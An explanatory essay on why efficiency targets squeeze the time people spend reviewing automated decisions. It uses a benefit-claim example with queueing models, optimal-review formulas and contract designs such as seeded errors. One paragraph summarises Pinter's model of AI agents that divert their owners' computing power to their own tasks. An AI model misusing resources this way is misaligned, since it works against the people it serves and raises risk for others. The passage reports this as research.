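# Productivity incentives and the time needed for human review of automated decisions

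## What human review involves and why it competes with the labour saving

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check a machine's decision about a case and change it if it is wrong. Benefit offices, banks, insurers and employers all do some review, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because managers have seen the harm an unchecked error can do. Review conflicts with some of the reasons for automating. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists quicker decisions on large volumes of information and easier growth among the benefits, but warns that errors can scale just as quickly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment tools, describes such processes as "explicitly designed to reduce human labour", and having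 a person check the results adds some of that labour back.

### The terms, in one benefit claim

Suppose a woman claims help with her rent and uploads a payslip. The office's software extracts her pay, applies the income rules and sets a monthly award. But the payslip includes £300 of one-off back pay, which the software has counted as regular income, so her award is too low.

That award is an automated decision, meaning a decision, score or draft that a machine produces about a case and that takes effect unless someone changes it. The legal sense is narrower. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decisions apply only where the effect on the person is significant and no human has been meaningfully involved. Systems that only follow fixed rules also count as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),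 from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The official who checks the award is the reviewer, and the working minutes she spends on the claim are the review time. If she spots the back pay and corrects the award, she overrides the machine, and the override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. If she approves the award as it stands, it becomes an escaped error.

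Override rates are hard to interpret because they depend on both how often the software is wrong and how many of its errors reviewers catch. If 500 of 10,000 awards are wrong, reviewers who catch 400 produce an override rate of 4%, while those who catch 100 produce a rate of 1%. A manager who looks only at the rate may conclude that the software has improved. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, gives the general form. With V decisions, a probability p that each is wrong and a probability d that a reviewer detects the error, the institution observes Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Reviewers can also change decisions that were right, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes separate rates for wrong outputs accepted and right outputs "corrected". To learn how many errors escape, an office has to recheck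 finished cases or put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the reviewers' queue. The EDPS describes a version of this in X-ray screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them.

### Before payment, on complaint, or by sample

An office can check the rent award before it takes effect, when the claimant complains, or afterwards as part of a sample. Checking before it takes effect may mean a short wait for the claimant, but it spares her a wrong award. Only a check at this stage keeps a decision out of the ICO's "solely automated" category, and the office must check every decision to keep them all out.

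Review on complaint starts when the person affected asks for it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the organisation up to a month to act on such a request, and two months more for complex ones. This kind of review depends on the person noticing an error and having a reason to report it. A claimant who does not know how back pay should be counted will not complain about a mistake in it, and one whose award is too high has little reason to complain.

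Sample checking finds errors that nobody complained about, but as the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened by then, and errors in cases outside the sample remain uncorrected. Reviewing only a sample does allow each case to be checked in depth. In SNAP, the US food assistance programme, state auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information, according to Chohlas-Wood (2026) in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. All states together review about 50,000 case files a year this way, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*.

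Some states also check SNAP cases before payment, and these checks can take just minutes. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced caseworkers spent under five minutes per case when they checked only income, and where a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. These reviewers were checking colleagues' decisions rather than automated ones, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long it would take to review an automated award.

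### What a careful reviewer does

A careful reviewer of the rent claim starts by reading the claim form, the payslip and the tenancy agreement, not just the software's summary of them. She then works out what she would award, ideally before she looks at the machine's figure. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to work in this order, because a judgement made first is less likely to be influenced by the output. Next, she compares the two figures, finds that they differ and traces the difference to the £300. The payslip does not show whether that payment will recur, so she looks for an earlier payslip or rings the employer. Finally, she records what she consulted, what she changed and why. The ICO expects such a record, and without one a later auditor has little evidence to work from.

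In an invented example, a reviewer spends six minutes reading the file, five reaching a figure, one comparing it with the machine's, five chasing missing facts (an average, since many files lack nothing) and three writing the reasons, which makes 20 minutes in total. A quick approval keeps only the minute of comparison, which then checks almost nothing because the reviewer has no figure of her own to compare with the machine's. She would catch a monthly award of £14,000 but not the back pay. Yet the system may log the same click whether she took 20 minutes or the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported as the average for doctors at the US health insurer Cigna.

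Short checks can be useful. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs SNAP, describes a state checklist called "2-4-Q" ("two minutes for quality") that reminds workers to confirm they have completed every required step before they certify a case. Two minutes may well be enough for that, but checking whether the worker got the income right may take longer.

### The capacity condition

An office can give each case a careful review only if it has the minutes. Naito writes the condition as

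V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L the reviewer minutes each one takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer minutes available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The inequality is hardly more than bookkeeping, though; the uncertain part is L, since somebody has to decide what depth a case requires.

Consider an invented office that handles 10,000 claims a month and gets 125 hours of casework a month from each full-time member of staff.

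| Way of working | Minutes per case | Hours a month | Labour saved | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 | 5,000 | none | 40 |
| Automated, 20-minute review | 20 | 3,333 | 33% | 27 |
| Automated, 3-minute review | 3 | 500 | 90% | 4 |

If a decision originally took 30 minutes, a business case that promises a 90% saving in staff time leaves three minutes for review, and sets that limit before anyone has asked what a reviewer can find in that time. Staff usually receive the limit as a throughput target, which is a required or rewarded number of cases per reviewer, in this example 20 an hour.

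Once 36 of the 40 posts have gone, it is hard to increase the time spent on each claim. The four remaining reviewers have 30,000 minutes a month between them. At 20 minutes a claim, they finish 1,500 and leave 8,500 households waiting. Even at four minutes a claim, they fall 2,500 short every month. Each extra minute also delays every case waiting behind. If a reviewer has 600 claims in her queue, spending one more minute on the current claim adds ten hours of waiting in total. So the pressure to approve quickly comes from claimants as well as from managers.

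The office could instead use selective review, which means checking only the cases judged most likely to be wrong or most serious if wrong. Giving 1,500 claims a full review and letting the other 8,500 through unchecked would take the same 500 hours, but the results would depend on how well the office chose the claims. Reviewing all 10,000 claims at the 7.5 minutes each that Chohlas-Wood cites would take 1,250 hours, still a saving of 75%. None of these totals includes correcting errors. If 500 awards are wrong, and reviewers catch them all and take 30 minutes to redo each one, corrections would add 250 hours, half the time budgeted for the three-minute plan.

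The volume of cases can also grow. Naito shows that if volume grows by a constant percentage while review capacity grows only by a constant amount, volume eventually exceeds capacity. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. The argument is meant for fields such as patent applications, where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy. It is weaker for a benefit office whose caseload follows the number of people in need.

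The three-minute plan is attractive because it appears to save so much time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who looked only at the time taken would reward the second analyst, who saved 28 minutes by leaving the two wrong figures for someone else to find.

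### Over-reliance and the speed-accuracy trade-off

Over-reliance, which the research literature often calls automation bias, means accepting a wrong machine output that the person could have caught. The EDPS cites an experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Agreement with the machine does not prove over-reliance, since the machine may be right. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool was good or that the officers were inattentive. By this definition, a reviewer who has 20 minutes but lets the back pay error through without checking has over-relied on the software.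 A reviewer with three minutes may thoroughly distrust the software and still let the error through, because there was no time to find the earlier payslip. Training might help the first reviewer, but the second needs more time.

The speed-accuracy trade-off is people's tendency to make more mistakes when they do a task faster. Lijo models checking with a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, an illustrative value, a three-minute review finds 45% of errors, a ten-minute review 86% and a 20-minute review 98%. If 500 of the 10,000 awards are wrong, reviewers miss about 274 of them at three minutes and about nine at 20. The formula probably overstates how many errors short reviews find, because it counts searching from the first second. If the reviewer spends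 two of the three minutes opening and reading the file, the remaining minute of searching finds only 18%. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the reviewer has no idea where to look, and an experienced reviewer often does. The state with the five-minute income checks projected that the checks, with simple rules for choosing cases, would cut its overall payment error rate by about a quarter.

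The trade-off holds for a given person with given tools, and better tools can shift it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial of an AI aid for people who check default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. Users were 6% more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. If the benefit office achieved a similar time saving, a 20-minute review would take 15 minutes and the labour saving would rise to 50%, which is worthwhile but still far below 90%.

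### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether human review remains effective under an efficiency target includes economic models, experiments and field data, each with different limits. Economic models show whether a reviewer's effort should rise or fall when pay or deadlines change, but the size of the effect depends on the values the modeller chooses. Experimenters know the right answer to every case, so they can count exactly the errors reviewers miss, but their participants rarely have a backlog or a job to lose. Field data come from reviewers who do have backlogs and jobs at stake, but the right answer is often unknown, and the cases that get more time may be the harder ones.

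Case reports and inspections can reveal internal targets and timestamps that a firm would not publish, but they tend to cover organisations that somebody already had reason to investigate, so they are weak evidence of how common a practice is. Telemetry, the automatic logging of what people do on their screens, records seconds per case but not what the person was thinking. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey which found that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking, but neither figure gives the minutes per case or the errors missed. A log of three-minute approvals therefore has to be combined with an experiment, which can suggest what reviewers miss in three minutes, while the log shows that people at work are really held to that time.

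## Models of how much review is worth its cost

To decide whether to spend three minutes or 20 reviewing each claim, the benefit office needs to put a cost on a reviewer's time and on an error. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) offers a theoretical model that includes both costs and covers any workflow in which software produces a draft and a person checks it. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and none come from a real workplace.

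### Review time, rework and the queue

The model starts with the chance that an error survives a review of length r:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance that an error gets through if nobody checks the draft, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of review removes, and κ is the rate at which review removes the rest. Lijo's search formula has the same shape, but its κ is a time instead of a rate, so Lijo's five minutes would be 0.2 per minute here. Each minute of review removes the same percentage of the removable errors that remain, so review catches more errors in the early minutes than in the later ones.

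An escaped error may come back as a complaint, a correction or an appeal that staff must handle. If this rework takes μ hours on average, an automated case uses r + p(r)μ hours of staff time. Automation saves labour only if that total is lower than the time the case would take by hand. Faster drafting by the software does not change the comparison, because Bartolucci and Vivo already treat the draft as taking no time.

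In the main example, a case takes one hour by hand. With automation, the reviewer spends half an hour on every case, and 15% of cases come back, each needing about two hours and 20 minutes of further work. The average automated case therefore takes 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%.

The queue can still get longer. For a team that supplies one hour of work per hour and receives cases at random moments, queueing theory gives the average wait as

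W = λE[T²] / (2(1 − λE[T]))

where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, T is the staff time a case takes and E means the average. Because the formula squares T, long cases count for far more than their number suggests. Manual cases cluster around one hour, whereas most automated cases take half an hour and a few take nearly three. At half a case an hour, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with automation. At 0.9 cases an hour, the manual team has almost no slack, and the wait is nearly five hours by hand against just over three with automation. The two are equal at an arrival rate of about 0.76. Below that rate, automation saves staff time on the average case and makes people wait longer.

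Many benefit offices are probably busier than that threshold. If more than one case an hour arrives, a manual team can never catch up. At 1.1 cases an hour, the office would have to automate at least 61% of them to stop the queue from growing without limit, and beyond about 1.18 even full automation would fail. In the model, the case for automation is therefore strongest where the office is most overloaded, provided the 0.85 hours includes all the rework. The result for quieter offices is less certain because Bartolucci and Vivo's formula treats review and rework as one long job. A wrong award usually returns weeks later as a separate case, and modelling the two separately would shorten the automated queue.

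### Which drafts to check, and for how long

Reviewers rarely give every draft the same time. A glance may show a missing calculation or an odd total on a payslip, and the reviewer forms a view of how likely the draft is to be wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo call this probability π. They write K for the cost of an escaped error and θ for the cost of a unit of reviewer time, which in their model is the backlog cost, meaning the delay to the cases waiting behind. Leaving aside errors that review can never find, the best review time is the one that minimises

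θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected cost of an error that gets through. Another minute is worth spending as long as the loss it prevents, κKπe^(−κr), exceeds θ. At the very start of the review that loss is κKπ, so a draft deserves checking only if

π > θ / (κK)

In words, the threshold is the backlog cost divided by the product of review effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. For drafts above it, the best review time is

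r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

Because of the logarithm, doubling the cost of an error adds the same number of minutes to a review of any length. Substituting r* into the formula for remaining risk gives θ/(κK), which is also the threshold. Every draft that gets a review therefore ends up with the same chance of being wrong, however risky it looked at first.

A longer backlog raises θ, which raises the threshold. But review also lengthens the backlog, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ that is consistent with the backlog it produces. They hold the arrival rate at 0.75 and compare an ordinary mix of drafts with one in which risky drafts are more common. The riskier mix needs more review and rework, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would get about 31 minutes of review in the ordinary mix and none in the riskier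 one. The average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours.

Reviewers in this example check less only because their time has become more valuable. The size of the effect depends on the chosen numbers. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that the equations can have several solutions, and they report the least congested one. They also acknowledge that a heavier load may not always raise the threshold.

### The benefit office at three prices

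To apply the rule for review time to the invented office and its 10,000 claims a month, suppose the software gets 10% of awards wrong, twice the rate in the earlier examples. Review finds the remaining errors at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so an error takes ten minutes to find on average. All claims look equally risky, and each minute of review uses one minute of the office's time.

If an escaped error takes 60 minutes of staff time to correct, the first minute of review prevents only about 0.1 × 60 × 0.1 = 0.6 minutes of rework. Later minutes prevent even less, so the best review time is zero. Under the three-minute plan, the office would spend 500 hours a month on checking and 741 hours on corrections, more than the 1,000 hours it would spend on corrections without any review.

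A wrong award also harms the claimant, who may fall behind on her rent, borrow money or spend days trying to fix the mistake. Suppose this harm is equivalent to another 540 minutes, which brings the total loss from an error to 600 minutes. The best review time is now ln(6)/0.1, or 17.9 minutes, and 1.7% of awards stay wrong. If a backlog then triples the value of a reviewer's minute, the best time falls to 6.9 minutes and 5% stay wrong.

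| Cost of an escaped error | Cost of a reviewer's minute | Best review time | Awards still wrong | Hours a month, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 0 minutes | 10% | 1,000 |
| 600 minutes | 1 minute | 17.9 minutes | 1.7% | 3,153 |
| 600 minutes | 3 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 5% | 1,655 |

The last column counts only staff time and assumes that every wrong award eventually comes back for correction. The work took 5,000 hours by hand, so even the 17.9-minute review saves 37% of the labour, though not the 90% in the business case. The rule can also be used to work out how heavily an office weighs errors from the review time it chooses. Three minutes is the best review time if an escaped error is counted as a loss of 135 minutes of staff time, so an office that settles on three minutes is in effect giving a wrong award that weight, whether or not anyone there has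 thought about it.

Whether 6.9 minutes per review is sensible depends on why the backlog exists. During a sudden surge in claims, shorter reviews may be best for claimants too, since they are waiting for rent money. If the backlog exists because the office cut 36 of its 40 posts, it could hire some of those people back. Returning from 6.9 to 17.9 minutes would take about 15 full-time staff and prevent 333 wrong awards a month. Preventing each one would take roughly 330 minutes of work, well below the 600 minutes of harm it would cause. Bartolucci and Vivo take the size of the team as fixed, so their rule can be used to decide how best to divide the available minutes, but not whether to add more.

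The results also depend heavily on the assumption that all claims look alike. Suppose a fifth of claims have a 40% chance of being wrong and the rest 2.5%, which still averages 10%. If avoiding an error is worth 600 minutes of review, the risky claims should get 32 minutes each and the others four. The average review then takes 9.6 minutes instead of 17.9, and the same 1.7% of awards stay wrong. Even if avoiding an error is worth only 60 minutes, the office would gain by spending almost nine minutes on each risky claim. The office can make these gains only if it can tell the two groups apart.

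### Errors that outsiders pay for

The software, reviewer and claims are the same in the first two rows of the table. The best review time rises from zero to almost 18 minutes only because the second row includes the claimant's loss from an error. The conflict between careful review and labour saving therefore depends largely on who bears the losses from errors. An office that had to bear the full loss of 600 minutes would want long reviews even if no law required them. An office that bears a loss of 60 minutes would be right, by its own accounts, to see an 18-minute review as a waste of money.

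In practice the office may spend less than 60 minutes per escaped error on average, since a claimant who never notices the mistake never asks for a correction. If half the wrong awards come back, the average is 30 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo make the same point that automation looks artificially cheap when its errors fall on customers, other teams or auditors, or in a later reporting period. The office's figures would show a real fall in its own workload, but part of that work would have moved to other people.

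Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the general argument in their working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In the economy they model, AI agents do most of the work, and each firm that deploys AI bears only a fraction of the harm from unverified output. The firm adds verification until the last bit of effort costs as much as that fraction of the harm it prevents, whereas the best level for society would count all of the harm. Firms therefore verify too little whenever the fraction is below one, and their effort approaches zero as the fraction does. In the benefit office the fraction is a tenth. Catalini and colleagues add that firms learn from one another's checking through shared tools and precedents, a further benefit that the firm paying for the checks doesn't receive.

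Competition can make this worse. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, summarises the argument that rivalry encourages firms to put systems into use before people have fully checked them. A benefit office has no rivals, but it has a budget and a waiting list, and the waiting list is much easier to see than the errors. If managers take into account the tripled cost of delay but only 60 minutes of the cost of an error, the threshold for checking rises to 50%, and reviewers should open only claims that are more likely wrong than right.

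Penalizing the office for errors would help, although small penalties may have no effect. If all claims are equally risky and there is no backlog, review is worthwhile only when the office loses more than 100 minutes per error. It already loses 60, so a penalty equivalent to another 30 minutes would leave review time at zero, while a penalty of 140 would raise it to 6.9 minutes. If claims differ in risk, review time rises more gradually with the penalty, because the riskiest claims become worth reviewing first.

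It also matters where the money for checking comes from. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work to their own tasks, which raises the risk of a loss to the whole economy. Investors in AI ignore the common risk they add, much as the office ignores the claimant's costs. Pinter finds that if all firms spend more on verification, people aren't necessarily better off, because wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and the agents' incentive to divert partly returns. However, moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. The mechanism has little to do with checking benefit claims, so the result is at most a reason to examine the review and automation budgets together.

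### Falling automation costs and slower-moving checking costs

If checking became as cheap as automating, the conflict would mostly disappear. Catalini and colleagues argue that it won't, and their case rests on two formulas. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost of verifying it is

w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until the outcome reveals whether the decision was right, and S is the reviewer's stock of experience. A firm automates when the first cost is below the wage it would otherwise pay, and it can afford to verify when the second is below its verification budget. As computing power grows, more and more tasks become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to verify.

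Verification could even become more expensive, because automation takes away the work through which people gain experience. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the hours of practice, so halving practice eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of verification. This applies quite directly to the benefit office, where the four remaining reviewers learned to spot a strange payslip by deciding claims by hand for years. Their successors won't have done that. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a substitute, but that would also take staff time.

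There are good reasons to doubt that the cost of verification is close to fixed, although a press release from MIT Sloan, Catalini's business school, contrasts its "stubborn plateau" with the "nosediving" cost of automation. The two curves differ because only the formula for automation costs includes computing power, and Catalini and colleagues didn't estimate either curve from data. They also list ways to lower verification costs, including better records of what a system did and tools that let an expert check more in an hour.

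Their definition of verification also contributes to the result. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that a program either passes or fails, they count it as execution rather than verification. If the benefit office wrote a rule that flags one-off payments on payslips, reviewers would need less time per claim. In the model, though, that check would now count as automated, and verification would still consist of whatever remained hard. Verification can therefore look permanently expensive while the total cost of catching errors falls.

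The layout of the work also affects how much effort review takes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) divides the verification of scientific papers into components that require very different amounts of effort, and points out that each reader has to reconstruct an argument that the author could have set out clearly once. In the benefit office, software that displayed the £300 beside the line of the payslip it came from would save every reviewer from searching for it. The trial of an aid for default judgments, in which users were both faster and more accurate, suggests that such savings are possible.

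Some measurements support a gap between the two costs. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, reports that the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it by machine cost over 20 cents, more than 100 times as much. The checking cost is an estimate based on the prices of web searches and model use, which can change. Twenty cents would pay for only 24 seconds of review by a person earning $30 an hour. But machine checks risk sharing blind spots with the models they check. Catalini and colleagues represent this risk with a large penalty, which they assume rather than estimate.

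Another difficulty is that t measures the time until a decision's outcome is known, not the time needed to review it. An error in a rent award might go unnoticed until an annual reassessment, yet a reviewer with the previous month's payslip could find it in minutes. Catalini and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that whoever approves a decision is liable until the outcome is known. That makes sense for a venture capital investment, one of their own examples, but it is little help in estimating how long a payslip takes to check.

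Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, liked the paper's ideas but thought that some of the economic theory was there "for the performance of theory" and read like AI-generated text, though he said there was no way to know. The acknowledgements thank four AI systems for their help with the manuscript. A more useful test is whether the mathematics gives a result that one couldn't have guessed from the assumptions, and on the widening gap between automation and verification it mostly doesn't. The argument about lost experience is more informative, because an office can watch whether new reviewers take longer, or miss more, than those who once did the work by hand.

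### Quantities that still need measuring

The benefit office could apply the rule for review time only if it knew κ, the rate at which its reviewers find errors, and the rule's answer is very sensitive to κ. At 600 minutes per error and no backlog, though, a nine-minute review is best whether κ is 0.02 or 0.33 per minute. In the first case, reviewers find errors so slowly that more time isn't worthwhile, and 8.3% of awards stay wrong. In the second, they find errors so quickly that they can stop early, and 0.5% stay wrong. Both offices would log nine minutes per claim, so only seeded errors or rechecks of finished cases could tell them apart.

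Reviewers cannot detect some errors from the file. If this were true of a fifth of wrong awards, the best review time in the 600-minute case would fall from 17.9 to 15.7 minutes and the share still wrong would rise from 1.7% to 3.7%. The harm from a missed error is even harder to estimate. The 600 minutes is an invented figure, and neither Bartolucci and Vivo nor Catalini and colleagues estimate how much a wrong decision harms the person affected.

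The office would also need to know how well a reviewer's first impression predicts errors. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and scientific discovery, considers a system that generates many candidates and verifies only some. It shows that the best split between generating and verifying depends not only on costs but also on how quickly the chance of being right changes down the ranking, so there is no universal formula. The same holds for an office that reviews only its riskiest claims. If the ranking is poor, the office can't achieve the 9.6-minute average in the earlier example.

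Bartolucci and Vivo describe the records that would settle many of these questions: time stamps, reviewer effort, error flags and a link from each finished case to any work it later causes. They expect the spread of case times to be the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on rare cases that may take months to return. They also list simplifications that could bias the results in either direction. Their model treats the team as a single pool, although automation may relieve junior staff while overloading the senior staff who handle difficult cases. It also assumes that longer reviews make errors rarer but no less serious, whereas real reviewers may catch the worst errors first. Finally, people with a reason to cheat can learn from a fixed threshold which claims will go unchecked, so some random checks would be necessary.

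Two other assumptions bias the comparison. The model gives manual decisions no separate error rate, which makes the manual route look better than it is if caseworkers make mistakes that need correcting later. It also assumes that reviewers never change a correct award to a wrong one, which makes review look better than it is. Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer minimises the organisation's costs, but a reviewer whose pay or appraisal depends on the number of cases closed may have good reason to stop sooner.

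## Models of why reviewers rewarded for speed stop checking

The rule for review time gives the number of minutes that suits the organisation, but the reviewer decides how many she spends. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs that combine several tasks. Their argument closely fits the benefit office, where a reviewer has to close claims and check them carefully. Her manager can count the closed claims but can't see how carefully she checks. If he raises the reward for closing claims, each minute of checking costs her more in lost pay and still earns her nothing, so she moves time from checking to closing.

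A simple version uses quantities from the earlier models. Suppose a quick approval takes m minutes and earns the reviewer a bonus b. A share π of awards is wrong, and checking finds the errors at a rate κ per minute. Let v be what catching an error is worth to her personally, whether out of pride, sympathy for the claimant or fear of an audit. She checks at all only if

κπv > b/m

The left side is the value to her of the first minute of checking, and the right side is what she could earn in that minute by approving claims. If 10% of awards are wrong, κ is 0.1, and a three-minute approval earns 60p, then she checks only if catching an error is worth more than £20 to her. Doubling the bonus raises that threshold to £40. More accurate software also raises it. With the original bonus and only 1% of awards wrong, the threshold is £200.

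Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract when an important part of a job can't be measured, even if the employer can measure the rest perfectly. They assumed that the tasks compete for the same time or attention, as they clearly do here, and that salaried staff will willingly do some of the unmeasured work, which is less certain. A salary also does little to encourage careful checking if reviewers must close 20 claims an hour to keep their jobs. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The office could have some staff who only check, but they would still need a reason to look closely at awards that are nearly always right.

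### The contracting paradox

The office could pay reviewers for correct outcomes instead of closed cases. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes more expensive as the software gets better.

In an invented example, checking a case costs the reviewer $5 of effort and catches 80% of errors, and a firm pays her a bonus B for each correct outcome. If a share p of outputs is wrong, she expects to earn B(1 − p) per case without checking and B(1 − 0.2p) with it. Checking therefore adds 0.8pB to her pay, which covers the $5 only if

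B ≥ 5 / (0.8p)

The bonus must be at least $62.50 when 10% of outputs are wrong and $625 when 1% are. It rises as errors become rarer because the reviewer would usually earn it without checking. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything collects the bonus 99% of the time, and the firm pays about $624 a case to obtain $5 of effort.

Few firms would pay that much. At a 1% error rate, 125 checks at $5 each catch one error on average, so checking is worth the effort if an error costs more than $625. But the firm does better by paying the bonus than by leaving the outputs unchecked only if an error costs more than about $78,000. When an error costs between those two amounts, reviewers don't check, even though checking would be worth the effort.

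According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may delay adopting the better software, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or prefer less reliable software that keeps people engaged. In the example, the last option can cost the least. Suppose an error costs $100,000. Software that is wrong 1% of the time costs the firm $1,000 a case in errors if nobody checks, and $824 in bonuses and remaining errors if somebody does. Software that is wrong 2% of the time costs $711 a case with checking. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which improving an AI system can similarly hurt a firm because people put in less effort.

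Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalize Bastani and Cachon's result. They assume that the reviewer knows how often the software is wrong and cares only about pay and effort, that the firm can't observe her effort, and that her pay depends only on whether final outcomes are correct. If her pay rises linearly with the number of correct outcomes and she is indifferent to risk, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least a constant divided by p. Random spot checks don't lower this average, because if the firm verifies one case in 20 and pays only on those, the bonus in the example has to be 20 times as large, or $12,500.

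The assumption that pay can't fall below zero also matters a great deal. A firm that could pay $6.25 a case and fine the reviewer $625 for each wrong outcome would get the same checking for an average of $5 a case. Few people would accept those terms, since even a careful reviewer misses a fifth of the errors.

Yin and colleagues argue that more complicated pay rules can't prevent the rise either, although the minimum payment may then grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. Their result is limited because the proof uses a single pay rule for every error rate. A firm that knows the error rate is 1% could instead pay a bonus for each batch of 100 cases in which all 100 are correct. A reviewer who checks everything would earn it 82% of the time, and one who checks nothing would earn it 37% of the time. A bonus of about $1,105 would then be large enough, and would average $9 a case instead of $624.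 But the firm would have to establish the right answer in all 100 cases, and a reviewer who checked every one would still lose the bonus on almost one batch in five. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a related contract in which people who label training data get a bonus if a quality estimate from a sample of their work passes a statistical test.

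The assumption that reviewers care only about pay and effort is the easiest to doubt. Many caseworkers would check a rent award because someone's home may depend on it, and the more they care, the smaller the bonus needs to be. But better software still weakens their reason to check, because there are fewer errors to catch. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some experimental support for the basic mechanism. It found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident.

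### Paying for errors caught, real or seeded

In the example, the firm wastes most of its money on outputs that were right from the start. It could instead pay only for errors the reviewer catches. The bonus would still have to be $625 at a 1% error rate, but she would earn it on only 0.8% of cases, so the average payment stays at $5 however good the software becomes. But a reviewer who earns $625 for each reported error has a strong reason to report errors that aren't there. If the firm rechecks one report in ten and merely refuses to pay for the false ones it finds, she is still paid for nine false reports in ten. The firm could afford to recheck every report if reports were rare, but the scheme makes them more common.

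Seeded errors avoid much of this problem because the firm already knows the right answer. If 5% of the queue is seeded errors and 1% of the remaining outputs are wrong, about 6% of cases contain an error. The bonus for each correct outcome can then fall from $625 to about $105.

Yin and colleagues go further and pay the bonus only when the reviewer corrects a seeded error, which they call a sentinel task. In the example, the bonus B must satisfy 0.05 × 0.8 × B ≥ 5, so $125 is enough. This condition doesn't depend on the software's own error rate. The reviewer can't tell which cases are seeded, so she has the same reason to check every case.

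| What the firm pays for | Bonus at 10% wrong | Bonus at 1% wrong | Average pay per case at 10% | Average pay per case at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct outcome | $62.50 | $625 | $61 | $624 |
| Each error caught | $62.50 | $625 | $5 | $5 |
| Each correct outcome, with 5% seeded errors | $43 | $105 | $42 | $104 |
| Each seeded error corrected, with 5% seeded errors | $125 | $125 | $5 | $5 |

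The scheme in the last row works only while reviewers can't recognise the seeded errors. If they can spot every one, they have no reason to check anything else. Recognising only some of them does less damage. A reviewer who thinks an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being seeded, rather than 5%, needs a bonus of about $156. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the software made and people corrected, since these look like any other mistake. Deliberately altered outputs are easier to produce in large numbers but may have a recognisable style.

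The model also leaves out a way to cheat. If the decision is yes or no, a reviewer who reverses every output corrects every seeded error without reading a file. To prevent this, the firm would also have to penalise wrong reversals of ordinary cases. This is less of a problem with a rent award, where the reviewer has to supply the correct amount.

Seeded errors also use up review time. To make them 5% of its queue, the benefit office would have to add about 526 fictional claims to its 10,000 real ones, which would take 175 hours a month to review at 20 minutes each. Yin and colleagues report that their method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. But their tests used simulated people who responded to pay according to the assumed formulas, so the savings are weak evidence of how real reviewers would behave.

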